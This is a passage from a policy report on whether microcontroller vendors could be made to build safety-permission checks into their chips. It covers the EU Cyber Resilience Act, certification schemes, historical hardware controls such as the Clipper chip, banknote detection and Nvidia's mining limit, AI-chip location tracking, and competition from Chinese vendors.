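The closest existing law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of "products with digital elements". According to Texas Instruments' *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*, it covers components as well as finished devices, so a microcontroller sold on its own counts as a product. The Act sorts products by how important they are to security (Council of the EU, 2024). Most are in a default category, and the rest are "important" (in two classes) or "critical".

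| Category | Chips in it | How the vendor shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Microcontrollers without security functions | The vendor's own assessment |
| Important, Class I | Microcontrollers with security functions | The vendor's own assessment if it fully applies recognised EU standards, otherwise an outside assessment |
| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant microcontrollers | An outside assessment |
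| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements | An outside assessment, or a European certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory |

A secure element is a small chip built to protect keys, such as the one that holds card details in a phone. In a recital, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) distinguishes it from a tamper-resistant microcontroller by how well the chip is designed to resist attack. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the text. One vendor's chips can fall into several categories. STMicroelectronics expects to place each of its STM32 chips in the default category, Class I or Class II, and to publish the result.

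The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require every product to have security that suits its risks, and bar vendors from selling it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They also require secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Infineon's revenue was about €14.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to Silicon Saxony's *Infineon extends its leading position in the global microcontroller market* (2026), so its maximum fine would be about €370 million.

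Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required vendors to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Vendors must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix. These duties also cover products sold before the Act, while most of its other requirements start on 11 December 2027, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026).

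The technical standards are arriving late in that period. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A standard for tamper-resistant chips is still a draft. Its public enquiry ended in April 2026 and it is due for publication in February 2027, according to CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026). That leaves vendors ten months to apply it.

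The Act does not require any check on whether an action is safe. Its purpose is to keep intruders out, and a robot controller with secure boot and an encrypted connection can comply while obeying a command to swing the robot's arm into a person. The annex requires manufacturers to protect commands and programs from changes "not authorised by the user", but a permission scheme might need to block a command that the user has authorised. The security technology used to comply with the Act would help with that, though the Act's legal basis would not support requiring it.

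The Act excludes cars, aircraft and many medical devices, including most infusion pumps, because they have their own safety laws. It also excludes products made solely for defence, including all purpose-built military drones. The exclusion of cars matters because three vendors have most of the market for car microcontrollers.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is closer to the subject. It requires that control systems not create dangerous situations, even when someone tries to corrupt them. But it binds the machine's maker, not the chip vendor. Its rules could determine which limits a robot maker sets, and a chip law could then require a circuit that enforces them.

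Such a chip law would take years. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main requirements start in December 2027. Governments could move faster in an emergency, but vendors would still have to design and test new chips.

### PSA Certified and SESIP

Vendors have accepted a good deal of outside testing that no law required. The processor designer Arm and industry partners set up one testing scheme, PSA Certified, in 2019. It tests a chip's root of trust, the small set of hardware and software that holds the chip's keys and that all its other security depends on. At Level 1, the vendor answers a questionnaire and a laboratory reviews the answers. At Level 2, the laboratory attacks the chip's software, and at Level 3 it also attacks the hardware.

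SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms) is a similar scheme from the industry group GlobalPlatform. It has five levels, starting with the vendor's own assessment and ending with tests as demanding as those for bank cards. Its main attraction is that customers can reuse the results. If a chip is certified for secure boot, the maker of a pump that contains the chip does not have to test secure boot again.

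The Cyber Resilience Act has made these schemes more useful to vendors. According to Flaherty in *Renesas certifies three microcontroller families for CRA European cyber resilience*, PSA Certified has added an extension for the Act to its Level 1, and Renesas has certified three microcontroller families. STMicroelectronics advertises certificates from both schemes in *Navigate the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*, and Infineon promotes its latest chips as ready for the Act.

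This supports the fourth claim, because vendors will evidently pay for security features and testing when customers want the certificate. Both schemes can also cover attestation, which a permission system would need. But neither requires an action check, and a voluntary scheme can hardly add one if customers don't want it. Each certificate also covers only particular chips, so a vendor can sell uncertified families alongside certified ones.

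### Banknote detection in copiers and printers

Colour copiers became good enough to imitate money in the 1990s, and central banks persuaded manufacturers to stop the machines from copying banknotes. Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings, known as the EURion constellation. The copier's software looks for rings at set distances from one another and blocks normal copying when it finds them. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out the pattern in 2002 by experimenting with a Xerox copier.

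A group of central banks also supplied a separate detection system to makers of printers and image-editing software. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003 without telling its customers. No general law required manufacturers to take part, and they joined voluntarily. Only a handful of mostly Japanese companies made high-quality colour copiers, so the central banks had few firms to persuade.

The control has lasted for decades but has not stopped digital counterfeiting. Inkjet and laser printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 1995, but nearly 60% in 2013. Plenty of people therefore got past the detection, perhaps with older printers or different software, though these figures don't measure how many casual attempts it prevented.

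Banknotes are an unusually easy case. Central banks design them, so they can print a mark for copiers to recognise, but a dangerous motor command has no such mark. Almost no honest customer needs a realistic copy of a banknote either, so the check rarely annoys anyone.

### The Clipper chip

The US government's Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting the police decrypt calls. The National Security Agency designed it for telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing the key for that call, encrypted so that police with a warrant and both halves of the chip's secret key could recover it. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid field.

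The Clipper chip required very few companies to cooperate. One firm made the chips, another programmed them, and AT&T sold the telephone that used them. The government did not make Clipper compulsory, but hoped that its own purchases and easier export rules would establish the chip as a standard.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the check. The field contained a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random field would pass about once in

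2¹⁶ = 65,536

attempts. At 38 milliseconds an attempt, a user could find an acceptable field in about 42 minutes. The call would then go through, but the field would be useless to the police.

The flaw was embarrassing, but Clipper's lack of customers was a bigger problem. Private buyers, especially foreign ones, had no reason to choose a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt when other encryption products gave it no such access. The government bought most of the telephones sold, and the project was effectively over by 1996. Having a single supplier had made Clipper easy to introduce but did not create demand for it.

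### Copy limits in digital audio recorders

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is the closest precedent for a compulsory check in cheap consumer hardware. Record companies feared digital tape because it could make perfect copies of copies, unlike an ordinary cassette. The law banned the import, manufacture and sale of digital audio recorders that lacked a copy control such as the Serial Copy Management System.

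The system used marks in the digital signal. A recorder could copy an original disc, but it marked the new recording as a copy, and other recorders that detected this mark would not copy the recording again. Every company selling recorders in the United States had to comply, but most of the important ones were large Japanese and European electronics firms. These firms had already agreed on the copy limit with the record companies, in return for an end to the legal threats against digital tape.

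Manufacturers obeyed the law, but it had almost no lasting effect on copying. It did not cover ordinary computers, which could soon copy discs and store music as MP3 files. In 1999 an American appeals court ruled that the law also did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, partly because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

A law on microcontrollers would have the same difficulty with definitions. If it covered only "motor controllers", a builder could use a general-purpose chip or a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi instead. If it covered every programmable chip, it would also apply to billions of toys, thermometers and remote controls.

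### Payment cards and eSIMs

Bank cards are the most successful case. The card's chip uses a stored secret key to produce a new code for each payment, so a criminal who records one payment can't reuse its code. Europay, Mastercard and Visa wrote the original specification in the 1990s. The card networks approve chips through laboratory testing, and a bank's computer rejects a payment if the code is wrong.

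Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung all wanted to sell chips to banks, and each had to pass the tests first. The card networks didn't need a promise from every vendor, because one that refused would have lost the business to the others. The networks also gave shops a financial reason to install chip readers. From October 2015, an American shop without one generally had to pay for fraud that a reader would have prevented. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by 87% between then and March 2019. Criminals moved to online payments, which don't use the chip.

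An eSIM, a secure chip built into a phone or other device, works in a similar way. It downloads a mobile subscription instead of holding one from the factory. The GSMA, the mobile industry's association, oversees the chips' certification. Before a server sends a subscription, the chip has to prove with a certificate that it is an approved model. An uncertified chip still works electrically, but operators will not send it a subscription, so a phone maker has no use for it.

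The system has had failures. In 2025 the Polish firm Security Explorations extracted a key from a certified eSIM made by Kigen and used it to download operators' subscriptions in readable form. But Kigen could issue a fix and the industry could change its rules, because the chips regularly connect to a network.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia introduced a control of its own in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many of its graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. It designed the RTX 3060 to detect the pattern of memory use typical of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The driver software, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limit.

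Nvidia could limit mining on its cards without anyone else's agreement, and it had a commercial reason to do so because it also sold separate cards for mining. Even so, the limit weakened quickly. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver without it. By August miners had software that recovered about 70% of the normal mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had recovered full speed. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, had declined to limit its own cards. Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining.

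This case is discouraging for a check on motor commands. Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, yet customers with a financial reason to defeat the limit did so in little more than a year. They worked on hardware they owned, as a drone builder would. A signed permission would be harder to defeat than a detector that can only infer what a program is doing, but a vendor that signed the wrong firmware would do as much damage as Nvidia did with its accidental release.

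### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. For more than a decade, its drones compared their satellite position with a map and would not take off in restricted areas, such as those around airports. A pilot with permission to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the area. Some owners installed modified software to avoid this check, but it applied by default to a very large share of consumer drones.

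In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these restrictions in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It argued that regulators now had other tools and that responsibility lay with the pilot. American law did not require the blocks, so DJI could remove them on its own with a software update. A voluntary check by five microcontroller vendors could disappear in the same way.

### Location checks on AI chips

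A similar dispute is under way over AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether advanced chips exported from the United States have been smuggled to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, but by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

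The bill is weaker than a requirement for built-in tracking. The version the committee approved lets the Commerce Department choose between software, hardware and physical methods, including periodic inspections, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* by Rehman (2026), who has no legal training. The department would have a year to impose a first requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. More advanced mechanisms would come only after a study of up to two years, and the department could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman also objects that owners could conceal that chips are missing before a scheduled inspection.

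Nvidia at first opposed such controls. In August 2025, when some policymakers wanted remote off-switches, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

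On 30 November 2026 Nvidia changed course. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports where each chip is, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Delay is useful because a signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most

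200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A smuggler can make the answer arrive later, but not faster than the signal can travel.

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. By July 2026, senators planned to add the bill requiring them to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

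The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. This is a reasonable worry about any addition to a chip, but it would be more serious for a permission check on motors, because an attacker who controlled it could stop a factory, whereas defeating a location check lets an attacker hide a chip or make it appear to be in the wrong country.

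### Why the microcontroller vendors are harder to bind than Nvidia

Nvidia has a much stronger market position than any microcontroller vendor. Analysts have usually put its share of AI accelerator revenue at about 80% or more. An 80% share alone adds 6,400 points (80²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, while the whole microcontroller market scores at most about 1,535. The US government can therefore cover most of the AI chip market through one American company, whereas covering the same share of microcontrollers means dealing with six or more firms under several legal systems.

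The US government can also offer Nvidia export permission, which the company needs for many of its foreign sales. Congress was considering a ban of at least 18 months on selling its Blackwell chips to China, and accepting location checks may help Nvidia keep the rest of its foreign sales. Most microcontrollers can be exported to most countries without a licence, so their vendors would get little in return for accepting a check.

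Microcontrollers also have different customers from AI accelerators. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and normally sits in a data centre with a permanent network connection and staff who can answer an inspector's questions. Microcontroller vendors have far more customers and ship thousands of times as many chips, many of which never connect to a network.

Even with these advantages, progress has been slow. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, but says Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000. Getting that far took more than a year of political pressure and the threat of legislation. Fleet Intelligence reports where a chip is, but Nvidia has not agreed to let anyone block what the chip does.

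### What the lasting controls had in common

The number of companies involved is a poor guide to which controls survived.

| Control | Companies that had to act | Could buyers avoid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card chips | Any vendor that wanted to sell to banks | No, because banks refused other cards | Lasting |
| eSIM certificates | Any vendor that wanted to supply phone makers | No, because operators refused other chips | Lasting |
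| Banknote detection | A handful of copier makers, plus printer and software firms | Yes, but few had a reason to | Lasting, though many counterfeiters got past it |
| Digital audio copy limit | Every recorder maker selling in the US | Yes, with a computer | Obeyed, then irrelevant |
| DJI's no-fly zones | One | Yes, with modified software | Largely withdrawn in the US after more than a decade |
| Clipper chip | Two chip firms and AT&T | Yes, with other encryption | Failed within about three years |
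| Nvidia's mining limit | One | Yes, with AMD cards or new software | Defeated in 15 months |

The checks in payment cards and eSIMs lasted because the chip was useless without the network's approval. Since the networks enforced the checks, new vendors couldn't avoid them and existing vendors couldn't drop them. The payment card check also benefited banks by reducing fraud. Banknote detection had no such network, but it barely affected honest users. In the Clipper, audio and mining cases, the check restricted the device's buyer, who could get the same service elsewhere.

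A motor check could belong in either group, depending on whom it is meant to stop. A factory owner would want a check that prevents an AI system from taking over the factory's robots, and would pay for it, keep it switched on and complain if the vendor removed it. Vendors could sell such a feature today without a joint decision by all five, and the owner would hold the signing key. The Cyber Resilience Act already pushes customers towards the secure boot that the check needs.

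A check that stops the owner from misusing the machine is much harder to sustain, because the owner would rather buy a chip without the check. The payment-card model would work only if the machine needed something that a network could withhold.

Some machines depend on a company that could refuse to connect, supply or insure them unless they have the check. Electricity companies already refuse to connect solar inverters that lack the required certificates, and could add a signed safety check to their conditions. An inverter contains both a microcontroller and power chips. Suppliers of DNA-synthesis chemicals could sell only to customers whose machines prove they have a working check, and insurers could require one for industrial robots. A home-built drone or a pump on a private site needs only electricity and a control program, so no company is in a position to impose the check this way.

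## Chinese vendors and the loss of market share by the established firms

The fifth claim in the vendor argument is that buyers can't avoid the check. The easiest way to avoid it would be to buy a chip without it from a vendor outside the law's reach, and most such vendors are Chinese. They already sell close substitutes for many of the leading vendors' general-purpose microcontrollers. They are further behind in microcontrollers for cars, but are catching up.

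Worldwide figures do not yet show the established firms losing much market share. Infineon's share of microcontroller revenue rose by more than five percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The five leaders are weakest in China, where they had 54.6% of revenue in 2024.

### GigaDevice

GigaDevice, based in Beijing, started in 2005 as a designer of memory chips. It grew after Samsung's 2008 exit from the market for NOR flash, a type of memory that stores a device's program. It released its first microcontroller, which used Arm's Cortex-M3 processor core, in 2013, according to TrendForce's *GigaDevice Goes Public in Hong Kong* (2026). The company later added chips based on RISC-V, a free instruction set that makes entry cheaper because vendors don't need a licence from Arm. Frost & Sullivan consider GigaDevice the first firm to mass-produce a general-purpose 32-bit RISC-V microcontroller, according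 to the company's *Application Proof*, a draft listing document.

By mid-2026 GigaDevice offered more than 800 microcontroller models, made on processes from 110 to 22 nanometres, including chips for servo motors, industrial drives and washing machines. It also sells motor drivers, and in the first half of 2026 it launched three new gate drivers for three-phase motors. A robot maker can therefore buy both the microcontroller and the gate driver, the two places where a check could go, from GigaDevice.

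GigaDevice is still a small microcontroller vendor. It placed seventh in Omdia's 2025 ranking with a 1.7% share, but that ranking covers only general-purpose 32-bit chips. Microcontrollers brought in 23% of its revenue in 2024, or roughly $240 million, which is about 1.1% of Omdia's total for all microcontrollers.

However, microcontroller revenue rose 49% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and industrial customers were the largest source. The company's total revenue nearly tripled over the same period, mostly because of a shortage of memory chips. 张 (2026), in *兆易创新，业绩炸裂！朱一明、葛卫东持仓未动*, reports that total revenue rose 226% in the third quarter, again mainly because of memory, although microcontroller shipments also increased.

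The memory boom could help or hurt GigaDevice's microcontroller business. It left the company with 18.9 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, enough to develop many new chips. But high memory profits also give managers a reason to assign engineers and scarce factory capacity to memory instead of microcontrollers.

### How long GigaDevice might take to reach 5%

Suppose GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue keeps growing by 49% a year. Omdia's estimates put the whole market at $22.1 billion in 2025 and $24.6 billion in 2026, a rise of about 11%. If both rates continued, GigaDevice's share would grow by a factor of 1.49 / 1.11 ≈ 1.34 each year, and the time it would take to go from 1.7% to 5% is

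ln(5 / 1.7) / ln(1.34) ≈ 3.7 years.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate and the starting share. The table keeps market growth at 11%.

| GigaDevice's yearly growth | Years to 5%, starting from 1.7% | Years to 5%, starting from 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 13.8 | 19.4 |

Growth will probably be slower than 49%. The figure covers only half a year, and part of it comes from price rises that began in the second quarter. It also includes a recovery from 2023, when GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue fell by about half. The 3.7-year result also mixes two markets, because the 1.7% share is for general-purpose 32-bit chips and the 11% growth is for all microcontrollers.

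A mandate could make the estimate wrong in the other direction. The estimate assumes that customers will keep choosing chips for the same reasons they do now, such as price and availability. If the leading vendors had to sell chips that many customers disliked, GigaDevice could grow faster than it ever has.

### Other Chinese vendors

A drone maker needs only one suitable chip, and many Chinese vendors could supply it, so buyers have an alternative even if GigaDevice never becomes large.

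| Vendor | Main microcontroller products | Buyers most likely to switch |
|---|---|---|
| China Micro Semicon | Very cheap chips | Makers of appliances and consumer electronics |
| Geehy | General-purpose chips compatible with STMicroelectronics' | Makers of industrial and consumer devices |
| AutoChips | Car controllers | Chinese car makers and their suppliers |
| SemiDrive | Car controllers, alongside processors for dashboards | Chinese car makers and their suppliers |
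| BYD Semiconductor | Car and industrial controllers, alongside power chips | Its parent company, the car maker BYD |
| Espressif | Chips with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Makers of smart-home devices, and hobbyists |
| WCH | Low-cost RISC-V chips and USB chips | Makers of cheap devices, and hobbyists |

Several of these firms already have customers in the West. Espressif's ESP32 chips are common in American and European smart-home products, and the company had shipped a billion wireless chips by 2023. WCH designs its own RISC-V cores and sells its simplest 32-bit microcontroller for about ten US cents.

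China Micro Semicon, which sells huge numbers of chips at a few cents each, is also growing, with revenue up 42% to 1.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 第一财经's *中微半导：前三季度净利润1.62亿元，同比增长6.34%* (2026).

Chinese vendors could not take over a large part of the market quickly. The five leading vendors earned about $17.5 billion from microcontrollers in 2025. If customers accounting for 5% of that revenue switched at the same time, their orders would total about $875 million, nearly four times GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue in 2024. Mature fabs were already short of capacity in November 2026, so many of those customers would have to wait. The wait would delay a large appliance maker much more than someone who needs a few thousand chips for drones.

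### What "compatible" means

A drop-in replacement is a chip that fits in place of another vendor's chip and runs the same software with little or no change. A microcontroller's program operates the hardware by writing numbers to fixed memory addresses. Writing to one address might set the length of the pulses sent to a motor, and writing to another might start a sensor reading. If a rival chip executes the same instructions, uses the same addresses and has its pins in the same order, a device maker can solder it onto the existing circuit board and load the existing program.

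Arm makes it easier to design a chip that matches another vendor's by licensing the same processor cores to many vendors, so their chips run the same instructions. The original vendor publishes the register addresses and pin layout because customers need them to write programs and design boards. A competitor can use the same documents to design a matching chip.

The STM32F103, which STMicroelectronics introduced in 2007, is one of the most widely imitated microcontrollers. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (Obermaier, Schink and Moczek, 2020) compared it with five chips from three Chinese vendors to find out whether these replacements were copies. Three of the chips came from GigaDevice, one from China Key System and one from Apex Microelectronics, whose microcontroller business now trades as Geehy.

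All five were separate designs. The researchers dissolved the chips' packaging with sulphuric acid and found that the silicon inside differed in size and layout. GigaDevice's chips contained two pieces of silicon, one for the flash memory and one for everything else, while the others had a single piece. The four replacements with Arm cores used a newer revision of the core than the original.

However, some vendors had copied software. Each chip has a small built-in program, called a bootloader, that loads the customer's program. The bootloaders from Apex and China Key System were more than 97% identical to STMicroelectronics' and differed only in a few constants, such as serial numbers. GigaDevice had written its own bootloader.

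One of GigaDevice's chips had a RISC-V core, so it could not run a program compiled for Arm. A customer would have to recompile the program and rewrite any parts that used Arm instructions directly. This is more work than a drop-in replacement requires, but much less than starting again.

An exact copy of a chip with a safety check would include the checking circuit, but a new vendor designing its own chip could leave it out. That chip could still run most existing software as long as it responded as if every permission were valid.

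Buyers can also end up with a replacement by accident. Obermaier and colleagues ordered some unusually cheap chips labelled STM32F103 that had the wrong identification code. Under strong light, the researchers could see traces of China Key System's marking beneath the false label. A device maker could buy such chips believing that they contained the check. A counterfeit would fail attestation because it has no secret key that STMicroelectronics has certified, but someone would have to run the attestation to find out.

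### What slows a switch

Compatibility is best for old and simple chips. Newer microcontrollers have more specialised circuits, such as those for security or running small AI models, and competitors take time to match them. Developers also rely on the vendor's software tools, which include ready-made code for operating the chip and programs for finding faults. If they switch to a chip that is only roughly compatible, they have to replace some of these tools and test everything again.

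Even a closely matched replacement microcontroller needs some testing, because small differences in timing or electrical noise can make a device that worked before malfunction. Makers of medical and industrial equipment may also have to repeat part of their safety certification.

Cars take the longest. The strictest of ISO 26262's four safety levels, ASIL D, typically applies to brakes and steering. Hazarika and Zhang of S&P Global Mobility write that car chips have traditionally gone through several years of qualification, including tests under extreme conditions, and that development often takes up to five years.

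Chinese firms are trying to shorten this work. On 24 November 2026 GigaDevice opened a joint laboratory with Desay SV, a large Chinese supplier of car electronics, according to *GigaDevice and Desay SV Establish Joint Technology Lab for Automotive Chips* (Sia, 2026). The laboratory will test the reliability of GigaDevice's memory chips and microcontrollers, adapt software to them and set up a standard qualification procedure. If that procedure works, Desay SV won't have to start qualification from scratch for each new chip.

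A simple calculation shows which buyers have most reason to switch. Suppose that changing vendors costs a device maker *F* in engineering and testing, that the maker will use *N* chips over the product's life, and that the check adds a cost *c* to each chip. Switching saves money if *N* × *c* is greater than *F*, or

*c* > *F* / *N*.

The costs and volumes below are assumptions chosen to show the range.

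| Product | Cost of switching | Chips over the product's life | Extra cost per chip that would justify switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised pump | $50,000 | 50,000 | $1.00 |
| Household appliance | $50,000 | 10 million | 0.5 cents |
| Car brake controller | $5 million | 2 million | $2.50 |

A signature circuit costs about 0.3 to 0.7 cents to make, which alone might lead a large appliance maker to switch vendors. A maker of specialised pumps would not switch over half a cent, but it would also have to load keys, obtain permissions and deal with locked chips during development. For a small firm, that work could easily cost more than a dollar per pump.

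### Chinese cars

The leading vendors' hold on the market is strongest in car microcontrollers, and the Chinese government is trying to weaken it. The usual measure is the localisation rate, which is Chinese vendors' share of the chips of a given type used in China. The rate for car microcontrollers reached about 18% in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Electronica Shanghai* (2026), which cites unnamed "industry data".

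The 18% localisation rate looks slightly too high for a share of revenue. According to TechInsights, five foreign suppliers earned 92% of world revenue from car microcontrollers in 2025, which leaves 8% for everyone else. Gasgoo puts the world market at more than $8.5 billion in 2025 and expects China's to reach 30.9 billion yuan, or about $4.6 billion, in 2026. Allowing for a year's growth, China would be about half of the world market, so 18% of its revenue would be about 9% of the world total, more than the 8% available. The localisation rate may therefore be a share of chips instead of revenue, or the analysts may define the market differently.

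The Chinese government reportedly wants car makers to use only Chinese chips by 2027. The goal is not compulsory, but officials have urged large car makers to use more domestic chips, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Carmakers Reportedly Aim for 100% Domestic Chips in Vehicles by 2027* (2025), which summarises reporting by Nikkei. SAIC, Changan, Great Wall, BYD, Li Auto and Geely were preparing models with only Chinese chips, and at least two brands aimed to start mass production in 2026.

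The wording of the goal leaves some doubt about which chips would count. TrendForce describes them as developed and manufactured in China, which would exclude a microcontroller designed by STMicroelectronics in Europe and made in Wuxi. But in the same report, TrendForce says officials encouraged car makers to use chips "produced or developed" in China, which would include it.

The microcontroller market as a whole will almost certainly miss the goal. The localisation rate would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year to go from 18% to 100% in two years. Car makers probably chose many of the chips for their 2027 models years ago. Some suppliers told Nikkei that even their customers accepted that a rapid change would be difficult.

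Chinese vendors have made uneven progress since then. In 2026 TechInsights' *3 Automotive Semiconductor Trends Shaping the Market in 2026* still described cars with only Chinese-developed chips as a possibility for that year. Forecasters cited by Gasgoo expect Chinese vendors to supply 35% of all car chips in China in 2026, but that figure includes dashboard processors and other parts as well as microcontrollers.

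GigaDevice has shipped a total of more than 10 million car-grade microcontrollers over several years. China builds more than 30 million vehicles a year. If each contains 50 microcontrollers, one year's production needs at least 1.5 billion, and GigaDevice's total shipments would cover less than 1% of that.

Chinese vendors have also begun to enter the most safety-critical parts of the car. AutoChips' AC7870x microcontroller received an ASIL D certificate from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland in May 2026, which makes it eligible for engine and chassis control. Another AutoChips family already controls seats, lights and wireless phone chargers. The certificate removes one of the main reasons for car makers to refuse a new chip, though they may still not trust it with the brakes.

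If this continues, a mandate binding only foreign vendors would cover a shrinking share of the world's largest car market. It would also miss some cars elsewhere, because China exported about 4.1 million vehicles in the first half of 2026, 63% more than a year earlier.

### Power chips

Chinese firms are better established in power chips than in microcontrollers. Hangzhou Silan and BYD are already among the ten largest suppliers of power transistors and modules. Hazarika and Zhang say that Chinese car makers are prominent in power electronics and are now moving into microcontrollers. Smaller suppliers are growing too. Revenue at Galaxy Microelectronics, which makes transistors and diodes, rose 36% to about 1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 第一财经's *银河微电：前三季度净利润9707.65万元 同比增长109.7%* (2026). The company credited demand for consumer and car-grade parts.

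Patents can limit where these firms sell. Infineon and the Chinese company Innoscience are in a patent dispute over gallium nitride chips, which can switch power faster than silicon ones. *InnoScience wins GaN patent battle against Infineon in China* (Huang, 2026) reports that Innoscience won a ruling in China in June 2026, a month after Infineon won one in the United States. Rulings like these could help keep a Chinese part out of the American market, but they don't affect a buyer in China who wants a chip without a safety check.

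Chinese vendors also sell the gate drivers and motor drivers that could contain a safety check. Someone who wanted to avoid the check could therefore buy the microcontroller, the driver and the transistors from companies other than the five leading microcontroller vendors.

### China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20

A mandate could also drive buyers away by making them distrust the chips. In July 2025, for example, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation and documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

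The regulator cited the American proposals for location tracking, as well as American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 had such a back door.

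In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and in September the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, according to press reports at the time. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

The suspected back door was only one of several causes. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 from April to July 2025, and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese AI chips. The security concern may have been partly an excuse. Even so, a US bill that had not become law was enough to provide that excuse, and a law requiring a foreign-controlled check in every microcontroller would provide a much better one.

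The pressure came from the Chinese government, not from Nvidia's customers, many of whom still wanted the chips. The same could happen with microcontrollers, and it would do China less harm, because Chinese companies can now replace many general-purpose microcontrollers, whereas they had no equal to Nvidia's best AI chips in 2025. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) reports that Chinese industry analysts say political uncertainty is pushing users towards domestic chips. The article is from a state-run newspaper and concerns AI and memory chips, so it is weak evidence of how microcontroller buyers would behave.

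Chinese authorities accept some security hardware in foreign chips. They have certified an Infineon car microcontroller for information security, and AutoChips' AC7870x has a security module that supports Chinese encryption standards. Chinese authorities would probably object to a foreign authority holding the keys, but they might accept a check with Chinese-held keys.

### The surveys of foreign encryption products

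The United States has tried before to restrict a security technology that other countries could also supply. In the 1990s it limited exports of strong encryption, so foreign customers often received American web browsers with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign alternatives to American encryption products. They came from 35 countries, and there were 149 more than a similar survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to the American ones.

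Foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. The Estonian firm Cybernetica promised "no backdoors", and Germany's Utimaco guaranteed that no national rule required it to deposit customers' keys with anyone. Another German company, Brokat, offered banks stronger encryption than the exported American browsers had. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, though it had barely existed four years earlier.

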